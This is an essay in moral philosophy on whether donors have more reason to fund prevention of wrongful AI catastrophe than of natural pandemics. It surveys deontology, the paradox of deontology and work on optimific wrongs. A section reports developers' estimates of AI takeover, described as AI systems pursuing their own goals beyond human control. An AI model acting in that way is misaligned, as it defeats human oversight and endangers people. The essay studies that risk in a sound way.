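# Do Bystanders Have Stronger Reason to Prevent Wrongful AI Risk than Natural Harms?

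## What is being compared, and for whom?

A donor has money for one grant and must choose between two applications. One comes from a group that works on natural pandemics, meaning outbreaks that pass from animals to people without anyone causing them. The other comes from a group that works to prevent a catastrophe that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) risk causing. Suppose that the pandemic grant would reduce the chance of an outbreak that kills 100 million people by one in 10,000, and that the AI grant would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion by one in 100,000. Multiplying the change in probability by the number of deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths averted for each grant. If expected deaths are all that counts, the donor has no reason to prefer either grant.

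Many people will feel that the donor shouldn't decide by flipping a coin. AI developers have obligations, which they may be breaching, and a virus has none. The donor's choice raises the general moral question of whether outsiders have more reason to prevent a harm when it comes from somebody's wrongdoing than when it comes from nature.

The example holds everything else equal, but real grants also differ in other ways. The evidence on pandemics may be better, or one of the fields may already have plenty of money. Some donors also give enormous weight to the fact that a catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent all later generations from existing. This consideration has nothing to do with wrongdoing, because it applies equally whether an asteroid or an AI system ends humanity.

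The donor in the example is a bystander, someone who could help stop a threat but neither creates it nor has a special responsibility to stop it. Researchers outside the AI companies are also bystanders, but the engineers who train the systems and a regulator whose job is to check them are not. Philosophers also use the word in discussing the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's version, the driver of a runaway trolley must run over five people or steer onto another track and run over one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that this change mattered because the driver chooses between killing one and killing five, whereas a bystander who leaves the trolley alone only lets five people die.

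To do harm is to bring it about, and to allow harm is to fail to prevent it when one could. Holding a baby's head under water until it drowns is doing harm; walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle is allowing it. Most opponents of consequentialism, the view that only the results of a choice make it right or wrong, think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The donor will do no harm to anyone and will allow some deaths whichever application they reject, so the distinction can matter to their choice only indirectly, through the reasons that the developers' conduct gives other people to act.

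### Harms, wrongs and reasons

A harm leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person who dies of influenza has suffered a harm, though nobody acted badly. A wrong is a morally impermissible act or omission, such as a parent's failure to feed a child. Harms and wrongs often coincide, but not always. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence greatly harms the attacker but, on most views, does not wrong them.

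A right is a claim that other people have a duty to its holder to respect. For example, a householder has a right that the police not enter without permission. An officer who walks through an empty house and disturbs nothing may violate that right without harming anyone. The philosopher Warren Quinn held that strong enough considerations can defeat a right, and that some rights are easier to defeat than others. It takes less, for instance, to justify entry by the police than by an ordinary citizen.

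A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when it would have better results. In the standard example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five dying ones. Theories that contain constraints are called deontological. These constraints usually forbid killing one innocent person even to stop others from killing several, which is known as the "paradox of deontology".

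Other considerations are pro tanto reasons, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed by stronger ones. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by has a pro tanto reason to stay out, because wading in would ruin a good suit, but a much stronger reason to wade in and save the child.

An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. For example, a mother has a reason to look after her child because the child is hers. An agent-neutral reason is one that everybody shares. If a drug would save lives, everyone has a reason to want it to reach the patients.

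Much of the dispute about bystanders depends on the difference between these two kinds of reason. An agent-relative reason need not be a reason for anyone else, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, an agent-relative obligation does not necessarily give other people a reason to support the act it requires. On one family of theories, morality requires each of us to "keep our own moral house in order". If the developers' duty not to endanger people is of that kind, breaching it could be wrong of them without giving the donor any reason to act beyond the deaths themselves.

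The donor's question is also about reasons more than duties. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* treats the duty to rescue in cases like Singer's pond as a duty of justice: the victim has a right to be rescued, and a third party may use reasonable force to make a reluctant rescuer act. This duty normally requires the rescuer and victim to be physically close. A donor is not close to any of the people a grant might save, so on this account neither group of potential victims has a right to be rescued by the donor. The donor can still have strong reasons to help both groups, and can ask which reasons are stronger.

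### Stopping a wrong, stopping its harm, helping its victims

Three questions about other people's wrongs are easy to confuse: whether to stop the wrong act, whether to stop the harm that follows a wrong already done, and whether to help the victims afterwards. If a man tries to poison a village well, a neighbour can stop the act by grabbing the bottle from his hand as he tips it. If the poison is already in the water, the neighbour can no longer stop the act but can still prevent the deaths by chaining the well shut. Once the villagers have drunk, the neighbour can only nurse them.

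Chaining the well saves as many lives as taking the bottle, but the poisoner still commits the wrong. Someone who thinks wrongdoing is worth preventing for its own sake therefore has an extra argument for taking the bottle, and needs to explain whether any of that argument also applies to chaining the well. The view that it is especially bad for people to die at another person's hands supports both acts equally.

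Work on AI risk includes both kinds of prevention. Persuading a company not to train a dangerous system resembles taking the bottle, and building defences against a system that has already escaped control resembles chaining the well. Where the line falls depends partly on whether exposing people to danger is a wrong before anyone is hurt. Work on natural pandemics has no counterpart to taking the bottle, because there is no wrongdoer to stop. Two AI grants that avert the same number of deaths could therefore differ morally from each other, as well as from the pandemic grant.

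Aid to victims raises separate issues. The Good Samaritan finds a man whom thieves have already robbed and beaten, bandages him, takes him to an inn and pays the bill in advance. According to the article on rescue, this is much more than the duty of rescue alone required. The donor's choice concerns the two earlier questions, since both grants aim to keep people alive.

### How large developers and others think the danger is

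The comparison has become practical because some people who build AI systems believe those systems could kill very many people. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an architect of the method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after it. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. On a podcast the following week, he said that the risk over the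 next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and stressed that he spoke as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Two months earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals and values people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He fears later systems that improve themselves, and he wrote that Anthropic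 does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, helping the victims afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention.

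These figures cover different outcomes, over periods ranging from one year to ten. Christiano's takeover includes outcomes in which most people survive, while Hubinger's 10% is for the death of everyone. Reports of a single person's estimate can also differ. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says he puts a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. None of these numbers is calculated from a record of past cases. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The estimates are therefore better evidence of what developers believe than of how large the danger is.

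These estimates are still high enough to matter after heavy discounting. If a donor divided Hubinger's figure by 100, that would leave a one in 1,000 chance of about eight billion deaths, or eight million expected deaths within a decade. How much any grant would reduce that total is a separate, harder question.

Sceptics reject the figures outright. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over the world and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to how AI is pictured in the first place. In the Knight First Amendment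 Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and oppose treating it as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Marcus's argument is strongest against the claim that AI will cause extinction. He accepts that AI carries many real risks, and a disaster could kill 100 million people while leaving most of humanity alive. If he is right, the AI grant probably averts fewer deaths than its supporters think, and the two grants may not be tied. The moral question remains for anyone who still finds them close. Marcus also calls it terrifying that people at these companies have found justifications for working on a technology they think is dangerous. That criticism does not depend on the danger being as great as they fear, just as a man who fires a gun into a crowd, believing it may be loaded, can be blamed even if the chamber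 was empty.

### What must hold for the developers' conduct to matter

Wrongdoing by developers can tip the donor's choice only if wrongfulness adds to a bystander's reasons for prevention and the risk from AI is wrongful. If wrongfulness adds nothing, a bystander has as much reason to prevent a death from malaria as to prevent a murder, and the developers' guilt concerns only them and their victims. If the risk isn't wrongful, an AI catastrophe would be an accident in the course of permissible work, and the donor should treat it like a natural disaster.

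The first claim can be stronger or weaker. Let the reason to prevent one natural death have a weight of 1, and the reason to prevent one wrongful death a weight of 1 + k, where k is the extra weight that wrongfulness adds. If k is zero, the two grants tie. If k is 0.1, averting 10,000 wrongful deaths counts for as much as averting 11,000 natural ones, and if k is 1, it counts for as much as averting 20,000. Any positive k breaks an exact tie, but real options are seldom so evenly matched, so a donor needs to know whether k is large enough to outweigh an ordinary difference in the number of lives saved. The value of k may also vary between cases. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued, about killing and letting die, that a factor that matters in one pair of cases need not make the same difference in every other pair.

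A moral theory that takes constraints more seriously does not necessarily assign a higher k. A utilitarian who counts only welfare sets k at zero. A consequentialist who thinks that rights violations are bad in themselves, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", gets a positive k, because everyone then has the goal of reducing violations. Deontologists take constraints more seriously than either, but their view alone does not imply any value of k. Quinn, for instance, thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because doing harm conflicts with a stronger right, and he denied that doing harm is especially bad in itself. A bystander who agrees with him knows what the developers may not do, but still has to work out whether that prohibition is itself any reason to stop them.

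## If an act is forbidden, must other people stop it?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), one of the best-known statements of constraints, treats rights as "side constraints", so if B has a right to life, A may not kill B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, this holds even when killing B is the only way for A to stop a murderer from killing three other people. Nozick left open whether someone could permissibly violate a right to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". That possible exception matters to someone considering sabotaging a dangerous AI project, but not to a donor, whose grant violates nobody's rights.

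Under the "utilitarianism of rights", which Nozick contrasted with side constraints, A should kill B, because W's murders would be three violations and A's killing of B only one. Unlike ordinary utilitarianism, this view counts only rights violations, not welfare. It therefore forbids the surgeon to take the healthy patient's organs, since the disease that threatens the other five violates no rights. For the same reason, a donor who cared only about minimising violations would ignore natural pandemics. If AI developers were violating rights, this donor would choose the AI grant however many more lives the pandemic grant would save. A more moderate version would also count welfare and give wrongful deaths some positive extra weight k.

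### Why not minimise violations?

Suppose a sadist has sent a trolley towards five people, and you can stop it only by pushing an innocent sixth person into its path. Pushing would violate one person's right to life, while doing nothing would let the sadist violate five people's. Deontologists hold that you may not push. In *Constraints, you, and your victims*, Steuwer (2023) asks why we should not try to minimize violations if everyone's rights matter equally. That question gives the paradox of deontology its force, and Nozick had already raised it against his own view.

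The Stanford article on Nozick traces the paradox to the assumptions that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that the badness of several killings adds up. Nozick rejected both, arguing that people lead separate lives and that no larger being benefits overall when one person loses so that others can gain. Rejecting the assumptions removes the contradiction, but a deontologist still has to explain why the constraint exists. The article calls Nozick's own explanation suggestive but far from compelling.

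In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) sorts other philosophers' attempts at a better answer by whether they focus on the agent, who would kill, or on the person who would die. Thomas Nagel's answer is agent-focused. Our intentions guide what we do, so someone who kills as a means of saving others is aiming at an evil, and Nagel thought that evil "should repel us". On a cruder agent-focused view, each of us should aim to commit as few killings as possible, so you should not push, because the sadist's five killings would not be yours.

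Frances Kamm's Guilty Agent case is a serious problem for that cruder answer. You have planted a bomb that will kill five people, and you now regret it. The only way to save them is to shoot a sixth person and lay the body over the bomb. If your goal were to minimize the number of people you kill, you should shoot, but most writers on the subject think the constraint still forbids it.

Kamm's own account starts from the victim. She holds that constraints reflect a status that every person has, which she calls inviolability. Nozick reasoned similarly that if A could permissibly kill B to reduce the number of killings, neither B nor anyone else would be inviolable. The sadist's five victims keep this status even though they die, because it was still wrong to kill them. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, from the philosophy blog *Hands and Cities*, raises a doubt about such explanations.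 It argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not important, in the right way, to the people who stand to suffer the harm. The five people in front of the trolley would presumably rather live than keep a high moral status.

Steuwer defends a relational answer, based on the complaint each of the six people would have against you. The sixth person can complain that you would kill them. The other five would also be killed, but their complaint about that is against the sadist. Against you they have only the weaker complaint that you failed to save them, and Steuwer argues that five such complaints do not defeat the sixth person's. He treats the Guilty Agent the same way. You planted the bomb earlier, but you are now choosing whether to kill one person or let five die. You owe your five victims special help, but that does not entitle you to kill an uninvolved person.

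### What the paradox leaves open

All of these answers explain why you may not commit one violation to prevent several. They imply nothing yet about preventing violations by means that wrong nobody. The neighbour who grabs the poisoner's bottle kills no innocent person, and neither does a donor who pays for safety research. No constraint forbids either of them from acting, but this leaves open whether a constraint gives them any reason to act.

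In Stockholm University's *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves called it an open question what theories with constraints should say about stopping other people's violations. We may have strong moral reasons to intervene, or little or no reason beyond those a consequentialist would recognise. Greaves observed that the second view would severely limit the reach of non-consequentialist ideas. They would govern our own actions but have little bearing on how we respond to other people's.

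Steuwer's relational account points towards the modest view. He adapts a case from Nagel in which a driver is taking an injured stranger to hospital when the car breaks down. The stranger is in great pain but will not die. An old woman in a nearby house is frightened by the driver's bloody hands and locks herself in a room with her car keys. The driver could bring her out by twisting her grandchild's arm until she hears the child scream. Steuwer thinks the driver may not do this. In a second version, the driver is passing the house and sees the woman herself about to twist the child's arm. Stopping to protect the child would delay the stranger's treatment. Steuwer thinks the driver need not stop, because the stranger's pain is far worse.

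The child suffers the same wrong in both versions, but that wrong takes priority over the stranger's greater pain only when the driver would be the one to commit it. So a constraint can be very strict for the person it binds without giving a bystander a correspondingly strong reason to intervene. Steuwer reaches a similar verdict about two trolleys, one that a villain has set moving and one that has broken loose by accident. He holds that someone who can divert only one of them may save either group of workers or toss a coin. If he is right, a bystander is not obliged to favour the villain's victims just because the villain is guilty.

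A victim-focused account looks more promising for explaining bystanders' reasons, since the victim's status is the same whoever threatens it. But the Stanford article notes that Nozick and his anarchist opponents agreed that a right against attack does not include a right to be defended by other people, which you normally have to acquire by contract. On their view, people whom AI developers endanger cannot demand a donor's money, though the donor could still have a reason to give it.

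### Segev's puzzle

In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev asks where a reason to stop a forbidden act could come from. In a case he calls Bridge, someone is about to push a man in front of a trolley to stop it from killing five people. In Transplant, a surgeon plans to kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients. A colleague can offer the surgeon a drink that will send him to sleep and make him forget the plan. Offering it would have no bad effects for anyone, except that the five patients would die. Segev thinks that, intuitively, the colleague should offer the drink.

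He uses wrongs that save more lives than they take to isolate the reason he is looking for. When a murder simply makes things worse, the fact that somebody would die is a reason not to commit it and a reason for every bystander to prevent it. Bystanders have the same reason to prevent a death from disease. In Transplant, more people live if the surgeon proceeds. If the colleague should stop him anyway, then the wrongness of the act, or whatever makes it wrong, must provide a further reason to do so.

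Segev looks for this further reason in three accounts of what constraints forbid. Some deontologists think constraints forbid doing harm. The surgeon does harm, but a colleague who stays silent only allows it. The colleague might break the constraint by cheering the surgeon on or handing him the scalpel, but not by failing to stop him.

Others think that constraints forbid intending harm, either as an end or as a means. If this covers only harm a person actively does, the silent colleague has again done nothing forbidden. If it also covers harm a person intentionally allows, the result depends on the colleague's motives. A colleague who stays silent so that the five will receive the patient's organs acts wrongly, because he intends the patient's death as a means, but one who stays silent out of laziness does not intend the death and breaks no constraint. Segev finds it odd to condemn the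 benevolent colleague and clear the indifferent one, especially as the intuition that someone should stop the surgeon does not depend on that person's motive.

The wider reading also has trouble with a case Segev calls Tracks. A trolley is heading towards a man on the track, and if it kills him, it will stop before it reaches five people further along. Leaving him there to save the five does not seem to violate a constraint, but the wider reading implies that it does. This objection is not decisive, because allowing a death in order to save others does seem wrong in some cases. Segev mentions Warren Quinn's example of a doctor who leaves a patient untreated in order to study the disease and save five others.

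Other deontologists hold that constraints forbid using a person as a means without their consent. If using someone requires an active step, the silent colleague doesn't use anyone. If failing to save a person can count as using them, the colleague violates the constraint, but so does someone who leaves the man on the line in Tracks. Such a constraint would also apply to anyone in a position to help, so it is hard to see how it would still be agent-relative.

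These theories may even support leaving the surgeon alone. Most deontologists think we should bring about good results when we can do so without violating a constraint or making a sacrifice. By staying silent, the colleague violates no constraint, sacrifices nothing and leaves four more people alive. Andreas Mogensen develops an argument of this kind in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2016). A donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe does not face that conflict, since the catastrophe would save nobody. But the three accounts, which explain why developers may not kill people, give the donor no reason to stop them beyond the deaths.

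### Three attempts to supply the reason

The most direct remedy is to give everyone the goal of minimising violations, whoever commits them. This would explain why the colleague should offer the drink. Segev calls it a radical solution, because most deontologists think of constraints as agent-relative. It is also what Nozick calls a utilitarianism of rights, and it would require you to push the sixth person in front of the sadist's trolley. So using it to explain why bystanders should enforce a constraint means giving up the constraint itself.

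The reason might instead come from the patient, the person who would suffer the wrong. Perhaps a right against being killed for other people's benefit includes a claim that third parties will step in. Segev replies that this restates the intuition without explaining it. Even if victims may resist, it does not follow that others should help them when resistance would cause more deaths than it prevented. We might excuse a patient who fights off the surgeon because nobody could expect a person to die quietly for strangers, or we might think that morality permits people to refuse so great a sacrifice. Neither point applies to a colleague whose own life is not at stake. Segev's reply is weaker where the wrong does no good, since helping the victim then causes no additional deaths. But in that case the threat to the victim's life already explains why a bystander should help.

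The last attempt appeals to concern for the wrongdoer. If it matters whether people have clean moral records, we help the surgeon by keeping him from becoming a killer. This would explain why persuading him seems better than drugging him, since his record improves only if he refrains for moral reasons. Segev doubts that we have a reason to protect the records of strangers, though a parent or friend might. He also points out that we would want to stop the man in Bridge even if somebody had coerced him into pushing, in which case he might bear little responsibility. The suggestion also has the peculiar consequence that part of a donor's case for the AI grant would be that it spares the developers from guilt.

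Segev leaves open whether the intuition is sound without a theory to support it, a better theory will turn up, or there is no reason to stop such wrongs. He also suggests that the puzzle might support consequentialism, which holds that every wrong is wrong because of its results. His survey shows how little argument there is for the intuition. Larry Alexander, one of the few deontologists to address the matter directly, writes only that bystanders "presumably" have a reason to dissuade someone who is about to violate a constraint, and to threaten them with punishment.

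### Wanting other people to respect constraints

Agents and bystanders could share a goal other than minimising violations. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) imagines that the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. On the usual deontological view, you should take special care that you yourself do not kill. Dougherty suggests an alternative rule: "Each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others." Under this rule, you should still refrain, but a bystander should also want you to refrain and should stop you if she can, even though the mafia will then kill two people.

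Dougherty finds this rule attractive because it gives everybody what he calls a shared moral vision. It also answers the complaint that deontologists care too much about their own moral purity, since everyone else shares your reason not to kill. But his main aim is to show that deontology can be agent-neutral, and he does not argue that deontologists must accept the rule.

Kieran Setiya makes a stronger claim about ordinary moral thought, that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, then in general you should not want anyone else to do it either. Richard Yetter Chappell discusses this claim in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) and finds it convincing. Setiya uses it to argue that a consequentialist could accept constraints. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) reply that his version of consequentialism fails to capture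 some features of constraints. Even if that theory fails, he could still be right about what bystanders should want.

In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell defends Setiya's claim with a story about two deontologists at the footbridge. Ard wants the five to live so badly that he shouts at the man on the bridge to push. When the man tells him to do it himself, Ard answers that he mustn't, because killing is wrong. He admits it would be just as wrong for the other man, but says this is no concern of his. Anders cries out in horror and may tackle the man to the ground. Chappell, who is a consequentialist, thinks both are mistaken but finds Anders more principled. He argues that people who believe in constraints should not hope that others will break them, or be disappointed when they don't.

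Ard's attitude is unattractive, but a bystander can reject it without adopting Anders's. One reader commented that a person might have no preference between two terrible outcomes. The same reader described six killers who each want to murder someone for fun, where the sixth killer's success would stop the other five. Chappell agreed that an impartial bystander should prefer the single murder, and admitted that he did not immediately see how to reconcile this with his view of the footbridge. If a bystander should prefer that the sixth killer succeed, even though that murder is as wrong as any killing, then a bystander cannot work out what to want just from knowing that an act is wrong.

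### From wanting to spending

A person can want something not to happen without having much reason to spend money on preventing it. Setiya connects preference to action with the principle, quoted by Chappell in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), that you should choose an action whose consequences you should prefer to those of any alternative. This principle is half of Setiya's definition of consequentialism, so a deontologist could agree with him about what bystanders should want and still reject the principle. A donor who accepts it has to compare the results of one grant with the results of another, including the people the other grant would save. That is harder than preferring that developers not endanger people when the alternative is that they do.

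Still, the difference between Ard and Anders affects what each would do from far away. Another reader suggested that Ard might be under a constraint against letting someone die as a means, and so would have to stop the pusher after all. Chappell replied that Ard would then regret being close enough to help, while a deontologist like Anders would wish he were closer if he were too far away to help. Someone with Ard's attitude has no reason to seek out distant wrongs, because distance releases him from the duty, whereas someone like Anders might well pay another person to intervene. If constraints give donors a reason of their own, it is most likely the kind Anders has.

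It is unclear how strong that reason is. Segev considers a lie that does neither harm nor good. We may wish that nobody would tell it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to let someone suffer even a fairly minor harm to prevent the lie. A donor faces a similar tradeoff, since money that goes to one group of potential victims cannot protect the other.

Transplant does not show that wrongful deaths carry a large fixed extra weight. In that case, a bystander is supposed to prevent one killing even though five people will then die of disease. If this were because one wrongful death outweighs five natural ones, 1 + k would have to be greater than 5, and k greater than 4. A donor would then have to prefer averting 10,000 wrongful deaths to averting 50,000 natural ones. But if the surgeon could save 20 patients and it were still right to stop him, k would have to be greater than 19. The figure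 rises with the number of patients in the example, so it cannot be a fixed weight.

Segev mentions a less common form of deontology that avoids this result. On that view, the good that comes of violating a constraint does not count in favour of violating it. The colleague can therefore stop the surgeon without supposing that one killing outweighs five deaths, because the five lives saved do nothing to justify the killing. The pandemic grant wrongs no one, so the lives it saves count in full. A donor who would stop the surgeon in Transplant can thus consistently hold that a death from AI and a death from influenza are equally worth preventing.

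## Should bystanders stop a wrong that would do more good than harm?

Some defenders of fast AI development argue that the benefits they expect from advanced AI, such as cures for most diseases, outweigh the danger, even if the danger includes human extinction. If they are right, a company could wrong people by gambling with their lives and still be making the choice with the best expected results. This would be an optimific wrong, an act that is wrong although no alternative has better consequences. A bystander who stopped it would protect people from a wrong but leave them worse off on average.

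### Footbridge* and Tracks

In *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, Andreas Mogensen compares two cases much like Segev's Bridge and Tracks. In Footbridge*, someone else is about to push a hiker off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You can easily prevent the push without wronging anyone. In Tracks, nobody is pushing the hiker. He is already on the line, and you could pull him clear. In both cases, the five will die if you save the hiker.

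Mogensen feels the pull of the intuition that you should prevent the push, but he thinks there is a plausible argument against it. The argument needs three premises:

- In Tracks, you may leave the hiker where he is.
- The hiker suffers the same harm in both cases, and the same five people live if you do nothing. Only the wrongness of the push could therefore give you a reason to act in Footbridge* that you lack in Tracks.
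- The wrongness of an act gives bystanders no reason to prevent it beyond their reason to prevent harm to its victims.

If all three are true, you may let the push happen.

The premise about Tracks seems plausible because leaving the hiker would not be killing him, and moving him would save one person but result in five deaths. Mogensen defends the premise by arguing that moving the hiker would be wrong. In his reply to Mogensen, *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, Thomas Sinclair (2016) points out that the argument needs only the weaker claim that you may leave the hiker. Sinclair doubts even that claim and suggests that you might have to pull the hiker to safety.

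A deontologist could also claim that allowing a death is easier to justify than causing one only when the threat is natural, and that standing by during a murder is nearly as bad as committing it. A case from Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, counts against this claim. You can save an innocent person from being murdered only by firing a gun whose recoil will break several of your bones. McMahan assumes that you may let the murder happen to avoid this injury. But it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to avoid the same injury. So the difference between doing and allowing harm still matters when the death you allow is a murder.

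The remaining claim is that wrongness gives bystanders no reason of its own to intervene. Anyone who rejects this claim accepts what Mogensen calls the Wrong-Preventing Principle: for any wrong act, there is some reason to prevent it beyond the reasons to prevent harm to its victims. The principle does not specify how strong this reason is, but to justify stopping the push, it must outweigh the loss of four more lives. Mogensen raises three objections to valuing the prevention of wrongs in this way.

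### Malaria, machines and murderers

His first objection is that the principle sacrifices welfare. Someone who values preventing wrongs for its own sake has a reason to move some money from protecting people against malaria to preventing violations of economic rights, even if malaria would do people more harm than the violations would. The loss of welfare is easier to measure with killings. For preventing the killing in Footbridge* to outweigh the five deaths, as in Transplant, it has to count more than five times as much as preventing a death from other causes. A donor who gave it that weight would save one person from murder and leave five others to die of malaria.

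This objection is powerful against any version of the principle strong enough to settle Footbridge*, but much weaker against a modest version. If the extra weight k is 0.1, the donor might save 100 people from murder when the same money could have saved 109 from malaria. The nine additional deaths are a serious loss and need a justification, but this trade-off is far less extreme than leaving five to die for the sake of one. A modest version can also tie the extra weight to the size of the harm, so that a minor breach of an economic right adds very little.

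Our reactions to everyday wrongs fit this modest version. In *Letting Others Do Wrong*, Tyler Doggett (2020) describes a friend, Bob, who tells his mother trivial lies on the phone. Bob shouldn't lie, but Doggett thinks nobody has to disconnect the phone to stop him. But the friend of a man who abuses children must step in. A defender of the principle can say that there is some reason to stop both men, but that the reason to stop Bob is too weak to require anyone to act. Someone who thinks only harm matters can explain both cases just as well, because abuse does enormous harm and Bob's lies do almost none.

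For the second objection, suppose a machine is about to push the hiker and nobody is at fault. No one is acting wrongly, so the Wrong-Preventing Principle gives you no reason to switch the machine off. If you feel you should save the hiker from the machine just as you should save him from a person, the wrongness of the push cannot explain your intuition.

A defender might reply that a human being is always responsible for what a machine does. Sinclair notes that philosophers disagree about this for autonomous weapons. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller hold that responsibility, though not necessarily blame, always lies with people, while Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow deny this. The reply is strongest when somebody deployed the machine knowing what it might do, and weak when the harm comes from a freak malfunction. Yet the principle can explain something only if even blameless malfunctions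 differ from natural harms.

The machine case is consistent with a modest version of the view, on which you have one reason to save the hiker from any pusher and a further, smaller reason when the pusher is a wrongdoer. But it weakens the evidence for that version. If people feel as strongly about saving the hiker from the machine as from the man, Footbridge* gives us no grounds to think the smaller reason exists.

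The third objection concerns wrongs that prevent other wrongs. Suppose that a murderer standing beneath the bridge is about to kill the five, and that the falling hiker would knock him out before he could attack. Preventing the push would prevent one wrongful killing and allow five. The hiker's death has a weight of 1 + k and the other five deaths have a combined weight of 5(1 + k), so the five outweigh the one however large k is. The principle therefore implies that a bystander should let the push go ahead. But someone who would have saved the hiker from being pushed to stop a trolley will probably want to save him here too.

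So the principle cannot explain why the hiker should be saved whenever another person would use him. This doesn't show that k is zero, because a modest defender doesn't claim to explain every such case and may accept that five murders are worse than one. The objection also doesn't affect a choice between AI and malaria, where only the AI risk involves a wrong.

### Other ways to defend the intuition

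Mogensen's conclusion conflicts with the views of Frances Kamm and McMahan. Both accept that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but neither thinks this excuses a bystander who does nothing in Footbridge*. According to a review of her *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm thinks that rights reflect people's inviolable status. That gives a bystander reason to respect this status, but respecting it need not mean making sacrifices to defend it.

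A further variation on the case of the gun with the violent recoil illustrates McMahan's intuition. The person who could fire it is so altruistic that they would normally accept the broken bones, but this time they hold back because the victim's organs could save several other people. McMahan thinks most of us find it counterintuitive that holding back is permissible here. But the enemy commits the same murder whether the altruist holds back to avoid broken bones or to obtain organs. The difference is that the altruist now intends to benefit from the death. The case therefore supports a rule against using people better than it supports a general reason to prevent wrongs, and a donor who chooses the pandemic grant isn't using anybody.

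Sinclair denies that we generally do wrong by failing to prevent wrongs that would produce the best outcome. Life contains more injustice than anyone could fight, and he thinks it would be strange to give priority to the injustices that happen to have good results. But he argues that in certain key cases we may not use the fact that a wrong will produce the best outcome as our reason for standing aside. If this holds for AI, a donor may leave the developers alone because fighting malaria is a better use of the money, but not because the benefits of AI outweigh the harm to the people the developers endanger.

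The legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2018), in *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*, looks instead at what the six people may claim from one another. The five are not entitled to use the hiker's body as a shield. In Tracks he may get up and walk away, and Ferzan holds that other people may wake him or move him, even though the five will die. By the same reasoning, a bystander may stop the push in Footbridge*. The reasoning should apply equally to a machine, since the five are no more entitled to a shield that a machine provides. Ferzan therefore rejects Mogensen's verdict on both of his cases. Her account is better at showing that a bystander may intervene than that the bystander should, because a permission to protect the hiker does not by itself give his death extra weight.

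In *The Violator of Deontological Constraints*, Alexander and Ferzan (2018) ask whether it is permissible to prevent a wrong that would do more good than harm, offer a solution, and then ask whether someone who is mistaken about morality is culpable for the mistake. The person on the bridge may sincerely believe that saving five lives makes the push right. An AI developer may likewise have calculated that the gamble is justified. If the developer is mistaken but blameless, bystanders can still object because the act is wrong, but an objection based on the developer's wickedness is weaker.

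Jakob Lohmar (2025), in *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, tries to save the intuition without giving bystanders an additional duty. He starts from the judgments that we should prevent wrongs when we can do so innocently, but that we should not violate a duty ourselves in order to stop someone else from violating it. He argues that an additional duty to prevent wrongs cannot accommodate both judgments. He instead treats duties as defeaters, which are considerations that weaken other reasons. The duty not to kill the hiker would weaken the reason that the five lives normally provide, instead of adding an opposing reason.

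This proposal, like the less common form of deontology that Segev mentions, lets a bystander stop the push even if k is zero. If it were applied to AI, the promised cures would count less in favour of a wrongful gamble.

### When does the gamble pay?

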